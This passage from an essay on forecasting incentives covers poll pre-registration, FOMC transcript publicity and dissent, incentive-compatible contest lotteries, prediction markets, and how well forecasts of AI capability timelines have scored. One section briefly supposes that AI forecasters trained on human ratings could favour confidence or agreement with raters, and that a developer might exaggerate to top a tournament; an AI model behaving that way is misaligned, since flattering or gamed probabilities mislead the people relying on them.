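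A pollster can drop a poll she has told nobody about, as Survation did in 2015. Sturgis and colleagues recommended that members of the British Polling Council, the industry's association, register each voting-intention poll before interviews begin. Each entry would list the interview method, sample size, fieldwork dates, and quota and weighting targets. Sturgis and colleagues accepted that registration wouldn't prevent herding. But a pollster could use the record to show that she hadn't suppressed a poll, changed her weights arbitrarily or kept interviewing until the results looked right.

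Pollsters don't seem to have adopted the idea. When the inquiry reported in March 2016, the British Polling Council changed several rules immediately but said only that it would consider how to respond on registration. In 2018 the Council announced that it had responded to all the inquiry's recommendations, but its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lists no duty to register polls. The Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) and the minutes of earlier meetings back to 2018 don't mention the subject either.

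The British Polling Council requires firms to disclose any change in method since their last poll. This discourages quiet adjustments, but it wouldn't have exposed Survation's withheld poll. Survation later used that poll in the Council's *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?*, published during the 2017 campaign, where it gave the 2015 figures and said its telephone polls were using the same approach. With a register, readers could also count the unpublished polls that proved wrong.

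Registration would be a burden, and clients who commission private polls may want to keep them secret. At the 2025 meeting, members objected to the work that one proposed rule would create, and one member warned that a different rule might put clients off. The Council can't easily overrule its members because membership is voluntary, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *The Politics of Polling* (2020) notes that Britain has no formal regulation of political polling apart from a ban on publishing results during voting.

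A registered plan can also turn out to be bad. If hardly any young men answer a pollster's calls, she should be free to change her weights, but she should publish the results under both the old and new plans. The plan also has to include the choices that matter most. The inquiry's list didn't specifically mention turnout models, which probably caused most of the American polling miss in 2026.

A forecaster can get much of the benefit without an association by posting her method and a publication date in advance and promising to publish whatever she finds. Withholding an odd result may then embarrass her more than publishing it, and she can tell a nervous editor that she has already promised to publish.

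### Named or anonymous forecasts

Some of the best evidence on how publicity affects dissent comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s, and most members thought the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years, so researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

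Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1989 to 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew the public would eventually read the transcripts. But the economy also changed during those years, and members may have had less to disagree about.

To deal with this problem, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared new and experienced members before and after the change, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build. In the discussion of the economy that opens each meeting, for which members prepare, newcomers began to use more numbers and cover more topics relative to their experienced colleagues. In the less scripted policy discussion that follows, they interjected less, covered fewer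 topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made newcomers better prepared and more conformist.

Hansen and colleagues judged that the better preparation mattered at least as much, because other members, particularly Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers had raised. This suggests that newcomers were saying something useful, but it isn't evidence that the committee made better decisions.

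*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tried to measure the quality of the decisions, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After the change, the rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents. The paper estimates that publicity still made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy. Members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates in order to look competent and unbiased, and the benefit of this usually outweighed the harm from conformity. The improvement came in recessions, while secrecy worked better in booms. Nobody can observe directly which recommendations were right, so these estimates depend heavily on the statistical model.

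Members may also have taken their arguments elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) writes that they settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. According to his figures, governors cast more than half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only four of the 76 between 1994 and 2013. The Fed already published votes before 1993, so the transcripts can't fully explain the change.

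Anonymity should help if forecasters with unusual views are keeping quiet, and publishing names should help if forecasters aren't putting in enough work, so whoever collects the forecasts has to decide which problem is worse. Delaying the release of names may not protect dissenters enough, since members of the Fed's committee changed their behaviour even with a five-year delay. A compromise is to give each forecaster a permanent number, as the Philadelphia Fed's survey of economists does, so that the organiser can score her without revealing her name to her employer or the public.

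Anonymity also removes the reward for being right, and in a small group colleagues may still guess who gave an outlying forecast. Letting forecasters claim their numbers afterwards would be a mistake, because only those who had been right would come forward, and dissenters would look more accurate to the public than they are.

### Publishing more than one number

A single number leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. The economist who forecast 1.5% growth but saw a 30% chance of recession could publish that chance as well. If the recession comes, nobody can fairly say she ignored the risk. Experiments suggest that people don't mind forecasts given as ranges, though journalists may quote only the midpoint.

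Since 2018, the British Polling Council has required pollsters to state that there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within four points of the poll's estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance that it is within two. The Council based these ranges on how final polls had performed since 2001, so they reflect unrepresentative samples as well as random error. But the error on the lead, which readers care about most, can be larger. In 2015, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee, the polls understated the Conservatives by an average of 4.2 points and overstated Labour by 2.4. Because these errors were in opposite directions, the polls missed the lead by 6.6 points.

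A forecaster can also publish both her own estimate and the one she reaches after considering what others think. Suppose the consensus is 10%, her research points to 40%, and she settles on 20%. Readers who see only the 20% can't tell whether she has weak evidence or strong evidence that she has mostly set aside. If she publishes both numbers, they can see that she moved only a third of the way from the consensus to her own estimate, and those who trust her research can move further. Critics can also see that she has already taken their opinion into account.

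If she publishes two numbers, she could claim success either way, by reminding people of the 40% if the event happens and of the 20% if it doesn't. She should therefore say beforehand which number she wants people to judge her by, which will normally be the adjusted one. Scoring both privately would show her over time whether she defers to others too much or too little. There is little direct evidence on whether publishing two numbers reduces the reputational penalty.

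Another safeguard is to say in advance what would change the forecast. An economist who puts the chance of a recession at 30% might announce that she will raise it to 55% if unemployment rises by half a point before June, and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. Her current forecast has to equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is, so these numbers imply that she gives the rise in unemployment about a 29% chance. A reader who finds that figure absurd has a specific claim to dispute.

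In June, critics will find it harder to accuse the forecaster of losing her nerve, and she will find it harder to put off a change that makes her old forecast look bad. She can't list everything that might matter, so if a bank fails in April and that wasn't on her list, she should still change her number and explain why.

### Picking a winner without rewarding exaggeration

A proper scoring rule no longer encourages honesty when only the top scorer wins, because a close second earns no more than last place. In the earlier contest, all ten forecasters believed the probability was 30%, and the one who reported 29% multiplied her chance of winning by seven.

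Paying everyone according to their score would remove most of the problem, but organisers often want a single winner. Witkowski and colleagues showed how to choose one with a lottery. If there are n forecasters and Brier scores run from 0 to 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − her own Brier score).

These chances always add up to 100%. The forecaster can't change the other scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by improving her own expected score, which she does by stating her honest probability. In the contest of ten, moving her forecast from 30% to 29% would now reduce her chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point.

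In a contest with many questions, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each one, gives each winner a point, and awards the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty is still the best strategy if the events are independent.

Luck then plays a bigger part in who wins. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, answer questions about events that each have a 30% chance of happening. A always says 30% and B always says 5%. The table shows how often A, the better forecaster, would win.

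| Number of questions | Best total score wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 53% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 | Practically always | 98% |

On a single question, the lottery is more likely than the ordinary contest to pick A, because B scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. Over 100 questions, the lottery is much less likely to pick her. This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary contest, because it assumes that A stays honest even when she might gain by exaggerating. In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and colleagues showed that a contest with many entrants needs far fewer questions if the organiser accepts a method that makes honesty only approximately the best strategy.

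Even with a lottery, if the organiser publishes everyone's scores, journalists may celebrate the top scorer instead of the official winner. That would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

### Bets and prediction markets

A bet tests whether someone means what they say. During the 2012 presidential campaign, the television host Joe Scarborough called the race a toss-up and mocked people who thought otherwise. Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama, tried to show that he believed his forecast by offering Scarborough an even bet of $1,000, with the loser's money going to the Red Cross. If the race was a toss-up, neither man would lose money on average. But Margaret Sullivan, who handled readers' complaints at the *New York Times*, which then hosted Silver's blog, called the offer a bad idea that would help critics who thought Silver partisan.

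Accepting an even bet reveals only that someone puts the probability above 50%, but prediction markets can reveal more. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so someone who believes the chance is 40% can expect to profit by buying at 30 cents. Her purchases push the price up, and she has no reason to pay more than 40 cents to look bold. If she can trade anonymously, she can also express an unpopular view without a reputational penalty.

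Not everyone can afford to bet on their beliefs. Economists often assume that doubling someone's money benefits them equally however much they have. On that assumption, someone whose entire savings are $2,000 should refuse an even bet of $1,000 unless she is at least 63% sure of winning. Someone with $1 million needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure. A forecaster who refuses to bet may therefore believe the forecast but have too little money to risk. Others can't bet because of their employer's rules or the law. If the people who can bet share a particular outlook, the market price may reflect it.

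Prices are also a poor guide to the probability of distant events, because bettors have to lock up their money until the contract settles. If savings earn 5% a year, a dollar in twenty years is worth about 38 cents now. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance should then pay at most 11 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in twenty years if the event happens, unless the market pays interest. A reader who took that price for a probability would think bettors gave the event an 11% chance.

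### How much evidence a verdict needs

Even with honest forecasts and a good scoring rule, readers can't tell which forecaster is better without enough outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of several independent events a 30% chance and another gives each of them 10%. When an event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 3 to 1, and when one doesn't, it favours the second by 9 to 7.

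A reader combines the evidence by multiplying these ratios. If 30% is right, about six of every 20 events will happen, and six would favour the first forecaster by 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴, or about 22 to 1. So it takes about 20 events on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, which most people would consider strong evidence. Bad luck can easily make it take longer. There is about a one in four chance that four or fewer of the 20 events will happen, and if four happen, the odds are just 1.5 to 1.

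The number of events needed depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Evidence from one occurrence | Events needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | About 9 |
| 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 | About 20 |
| 30% | 25% | 1.2 to 1 | About 470 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | About 210 |

In 2016, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump almost a 30% chance of winning the presidency, and the *New York Times*'s gave him 15%. If 30% were right and the two forecasts differed by that much in every election, it would take about 42 elections, or nearly 170 years at one every four years, for the results to favor FiveThirtyEight's forecasts by 20 to 1.

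Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood similarly argue in a 2024 paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, that it will take decades, and for some purposes much longer, to learn whether these forecasts are reliable. Counting each state as a separate election helps less than it might seem to, because polls tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once.

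Forecasters can build a record faster with questions that resolve every week or month. These questions take time to answer and don't always test the right skill, because someone who is good at forecasting next month's unemployment may be bad at forecasting a financial crisis. An employer can help by agreeing in advance to judge a forecaster on, say, their next 50 scored forecasts. Otherwise, the employer is likely to judge them on whichever miss attracted the most attention.

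### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which lets them build a track record much faster than people can. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

An AI system has no career to protect, but the company that sells it has a reputation and competitors, so it matters how the company trains the system. Training on a proper scoring rule should favour honest probabilities, while training on people's ratings of its answers could favour whatever the raters like, including confidence or agreement with their own opinions. A company that wants first place in a forecasting tournament has the same reason to exaggerate as a human contestant.

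The information a system receives could also pull it towards the consensus, since news reports and betting odds contain other people's forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median human forecast, which made the models' forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate. But simply averaging the models' original forecasts with the human ones worked better, which suggests that the models didn't give the human forecast the right weight.

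That isn't enough to show herding, and newer systems may behave differently. A developer could test for it by running the same system on the same questions twice, once with other people's forecasts and once without. Nobody can do this with an economist, because she can't forget what her colleagues think. If the system gives 30% without the other forecasts and 12% with a consensus of 10%, and events like these happen about 20% of the time, it is moving too far towards the consensus. With hundreds of such questions, the developer could measure this fairly precisely.

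Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. AI systems may have made the same mistake as humans because they relied on human opinions, or because both expected the future to resemble the past. Removing human forecasts from the systems' inputs would help show which explanation is right, though the systems would still have learned from human writing during training.

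AI systems also seem weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if unemployment rises. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, changing one thing, to see how often each outcome happens. A forecaster who asks an AI system what would change her forecast should treat its answer more cautiously than its main forecast.

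A forecast from an AI system with a strong record can help protect a forecaster whose own estimate is unpopular. If she says 30%, the consensus is 5%, and the system gives 25%, her critics will find it harder to dismiss her as an alarmist. But if most forecasters consult the same few systems, their forecasts will agree more closely without containing more evidence, and those who depart from the AI forecast may look foolish. Forecasters can limit this problem by writing down their own view before they consult an AI system.

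## Giving and judging a probability for AI capability timelines

Different AI forecasts have been unpopular in different decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, wrote a report for the RAND Corporation that compared AI to alchemy and doubted that its early successes would lead to much more. AI researchers at MIT shunned him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA there, recalled being the only one of them willing to be seen having lunch with Dreyfus. Dreyfus's critics enjoyed his loss to an MIT chess program in 1967, though the game had little bearing on Simon's forecast. When Simon's deadline passed in 1985, machines still could not do most jobs.

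By then it was becoming embarrassing to predict an early date. The *New York Times* reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Shane Legg was one of the few who talked openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. According to TIME, he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build it. Legg later recalled that talking about human-level AI in those years marked a researcher as a crank.

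Dreyfus's colleagues punished him for doubting a forecast that failed, and Legg's punished him for taking seriously an outcome that now looks much more likely. Unpopularity alone is therefore no guide to whether a timeline is too early or too late.

### How recent forecasts scored

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

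Many of these forecasts come from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025. The table covers three of the measures it has asked about:

- FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days.
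- The METR time horizon, named after the research group that measures it, is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert.
- Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
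| FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| METR time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

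Todd blames his early misses mainly on not knowing whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misread the benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent later step is from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

The METR forecasts fit this explanation well. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports that the record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. In 2025 METR had estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the same as the median expert forecast. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's figure. The experts may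 have extrapolated the older trend, though they could have reached 3.4 hours another way.

This also means the misses in the table aren't independent. A forecaster who expected the slower trend would have been too low on mathematics, coding and probably revenue, so several misses may reflect one mistake.

Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd notes that by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

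Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one of these problems by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. That median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Similarly, a median date doesn't show a researcher's whole forecast. A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have given a 5% chance of a solution by 2027, and she would have been less wrong than the date suggests.

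Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came much closer when he predicted in 2025 that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "pure fantasy" and pointed out that AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. A year after their article, AI resolved a problem that had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that others had verified the result by the following morning.

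Davis and Marcus had a reasonable argument for a low probability, because one theorem in almost thirty years is a poor record. But two AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and that was a reason not to dismiss the idea completely. If Davis and Marcus had written "3%", readers could now score the forecast and see how likely they thought they were to be wrong. Schmidt didn't give a probability either, and he didn't say what would count as a world-class mathematician.

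Some groups have forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, who forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on one and too low on two. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged several years later that overall they had got the pace "just right".

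Todd's verdict applies to what AI can do and what companies earn from it. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment yet. Epoch AI's forecasters overestimated how worried the public would be, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and overestimate how soon its effects will arrive, so a single verdict on whether she was "too optimistic about AI" may be useless.

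### The most likely year and the median

The best-known early forecast of this period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company whose AI takes over its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. It includes many specific figures so that people can check them later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it, while Marcus dismissed parts of it as science fiction.

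Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

These can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, then 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% in the next four years. The right half of the table shows what she should believe if 2027 passes without it and she learns nothing else. She divides each remaining chance, including the chance that AGI arrives after 2031 or never, by 0.8 so that they add up to 100%.

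| Year | Chance that year | Chance by the end of it | Chance that year, once 2027 has passed | Chance by the end of it, once 2027 has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 19% | 19% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% | 15% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% | 10% | 56% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she gives an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without it. If it does, that is only slight evidence against her forecast. If a sceptic had given 2027 a 2% chance, the odds favouring the sceptic's forecast over hers would rise by a factor of about 1.2.

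Her median would then move from 2030 to 2031 and her most likely year from 2027 to 2028, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. An honest forecaster can therefore say several years in a row that next year is the most likely one, and sound like someone who keeps postponing a failed prediction. To tell the difference, readers need to know how much probability she put on each year. This forecaster gave a 43% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2030.

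When a forecaster moves her dates later, journalists tend to report it as a retreat. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes a news story headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". 80,000 Hours explains that enthusiasm faded during 2025 because new models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not improved nearly as much at messier work. A forecaster who moved her dates later for that reason was responding to evidence, and a headline about a delay gives other forecasters a reason not to do the same.

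The scenario's figures have held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites a later update from the same group of 70% to 90%. At 65%, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029; at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to take longer than this simple calculation implies, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow.

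They graded their own work, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Their main averages ranged from 58% to 66%, but counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published the individual results, so others can check them. The scenario was too fast in some places and too slow in others. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

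A median date can also mislead when it is conditional on the event happening. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates were conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. A person who gave both of the experts' median answers would be giving a 40% chance by 2050, and her overall median would be in the late 2050s.

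When comparing forecasts, the event matters as much as the date. The panel's definition requires AI to beat a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Lifland's median in the early 2030s is for a much narrower event, the full automation of coding, so someone could consistently believe both that forecast and the one for 2050.

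A change in the median over time is also hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, but leaves open whether they were responding to progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The median was 45 years away in the first survey, in 2016, and 24 years away in the second, in 2023. Researchers who always expected AGI in about twenty years would have said about 2036 in the first survey, so habit can't explain the whole change.

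### Lists of hits and misses

Some people judge forecasts by listing famous predictions and marking each one right or wrong. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, only one of which came true. That appears to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

The two measure different things. The Ledger lists the "loudest" predictions, and people usually get attention by naming an early date. Early dates also fail sooner. A prediction of "by 2025" is wrong on 1 January 2026, while "not before 2050" may not be proved wrong for decades. The researchers whose median forecast for a Millennium-class problem was 2054 made a far larger error than most people on the list, but nobody remembers them individually because they were answering a survey.

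A list of successes and failures can also hide the probabilities that forecasters gave. For its one success, the Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with predicting that AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2025. In a public exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance above 16%, and Christiano had put it at about 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, but both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. If AI had failed, a list of this kind would have counted Yudkowsky's 16% as a miss.

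Probably the most famous wrong forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

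Although the number of radiologists is a good test of Hinton's advice, it is a poor test of his forecast that software would do better than radiologists. The Ledger graded him on whether software had replaced them. Software could read scans more accurately than radiologists even as hospitals hired more of them to talk to patients, perform procedures and deal with a growing number of scans. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Few people were interested in the distinction by then because he hadn't made it in 2016.

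The remark didn't harm Hinton's career, since he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But critics can still bring it up a decade later whenever he says something alarming about AI. If he had given a 40% chance that software would beat the average radiologist at reading chest X-rays by 2021, and left out the advice about training, he would have been much harder to ridicule, but the remark would also have been much less famous.

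Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar mistake in March 2025 when he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The Ledger marks this as a miss. In October, Amodei said it was already true inside Anthropic, but in March he hadn't said whose code he meant, and most listeners reasonably assumed he meant everyone's. The share of code is also a poor measure of what AI contributes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. So even a correct 90% forecast could have misled anyone who took it to mean software companies would need few programmers.

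### Whether fear of looking odd explains the slow forecasts

Kokotajlo has said that people avoid forecasting odd-sounding outcomes because it makes them look odd. His own record partly supports this. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that must have sounded like science fiction to most readers. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would reason through problems by writing notes to themselves, and then become agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split between ideological camps, and he now says he was probably wrong that AI would change people's political views. Those political and cultural predictions sounded odd too, so being willing to sound odd isn't enough to make a forecaster accurate.

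People don't seem to have predicted faster progress in private, which suggests that fear of looking odd was not the main reason that forecasts were too slow. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group runs its researcher surveys, using the 2023 survey as an example. The group wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, did not mention AI risk in the invitation, and paid participants $50. About 15% responded. The organisers could see names, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) released individual responses only in anonymised form. The December 2024 survey used a very similar method. Its respondents had little reason to fear for their reputations, yet their median date for a Millennium-class problem was almost three decades too late.

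Forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress when they had money at stake. Murphy and colleagues pay experts up to $2,000 a year and offer accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. An earlier contest, examined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also rewarded accurate forecasts. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts, made their predictions in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, and that the superforecasters underestimated them most.

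The revenue forecasts point the same way. Predicting that a fast-growing company will grow even faster doesn't make anyone look like a crank, but Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. These forecasters were also willing to state unusual opinions. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

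Reputation therefore can't be the main cause. It may still have an indirect effect that private surveys wouldn't detect. If researchers in the 2000s avoided studying human-level AI because the subject was embarrassing, later researchers had less evidence to learn from. A researcher who sincerely says 2054 may be relying on colleagues who never looked into the question. This would be closer to an information cascade than to herding, because she believes what she says.

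Some questions also lead forecasters to consider what their colleagues will say. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that one of the panel's questions asks what percentage of panelists will say in 2030 that progress has been rapid, but the published results treat the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be fast but thinks half her colleagues won't admit it should answer 50%.

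Todd's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, particularly his own forecasting record. He says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, as one would expect if he had lacked information rather than courage. But uncertainty about the trend becomes a weaker excuse each time forecasters repeat the mistake. Those whose forecasts were too slow in 2022 and again in 2025 had good reason to adjust, and the experts who forecast 3.4 hours in the spring of 2026 still seem not to have adjusted enough. This may be due to habit, trust in their older methods or a wish not to appear to give in to hype, and the surveys can't distinguish between these motives.

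### What company leaders gain from early dates

By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027*. An early date helps a company raise money, recruit researchers who don't want to miss AGI's development, and persuade customers to sign up before their competitors do. If the date passes without AGI, the company will already have spent the money and hired the staff. Brokerage firms had similar reasons to promote analysts whose forecasts were too high.

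Leaders may also believe what they say. They see results from models that the public can't use yet, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found a company to build it. Legg's forecasts are useful evidence of sincere belief because he made them before there was much money in the subject. At the end of 2011 he published a distribution with 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average. He had co-founded a small company by then, so he had some stake in the answer, but most researchers still considered an early date embarrassing.

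Todd suggests reading a company leader's promise of something in six months as six to 18 months, which would have worked well over the 18 months he examined. He worked out this rule after seeing the results, and it covers one period of fast progress, so stretching a promise of five years to 15 in the same way would be risky. Some forecasts missed by more than the rule allows, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Companies can also overestimate their own income. In October 2026 the Ledger noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

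Even so, someone who dismissed the leaders' dates as marketing and used the median expert's dates instead would have been less accurate on most of the questions Todd scored. A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong or by how much.

### A model timeline statement

A forecaster can avoid most of these misunderstandings by defining the event, giving its probability by several dates, and saying how likely it is never to happen. She should also state any financial interest, since readers will look for one. A researcher who expected AGI in the 2030s might publish something like this in December 2026:

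> By "AGI" I mean an AI system on general sale that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% or more of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. I give it a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2050. The other 25% covers later dates and the chance that it never happens. The most likely year is 2029, but I give it only a 10% chance, so I would not want it reported as my prediction. On my own evidence alone I would say 40% by the end of 2030, but I have lowered that to 30% because well-informed people disagree with me, and I want to be judged on the 30%. If by the end of 2027 AI can complete software tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week, with 80% reliability, I will raise my figure for 2030 to 45%. Otherwise I will lower it to 20%. I think there is a 40% chance that AI will meet that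 test. I own no shares in AI companies, but one of them paid for part of my research last year.

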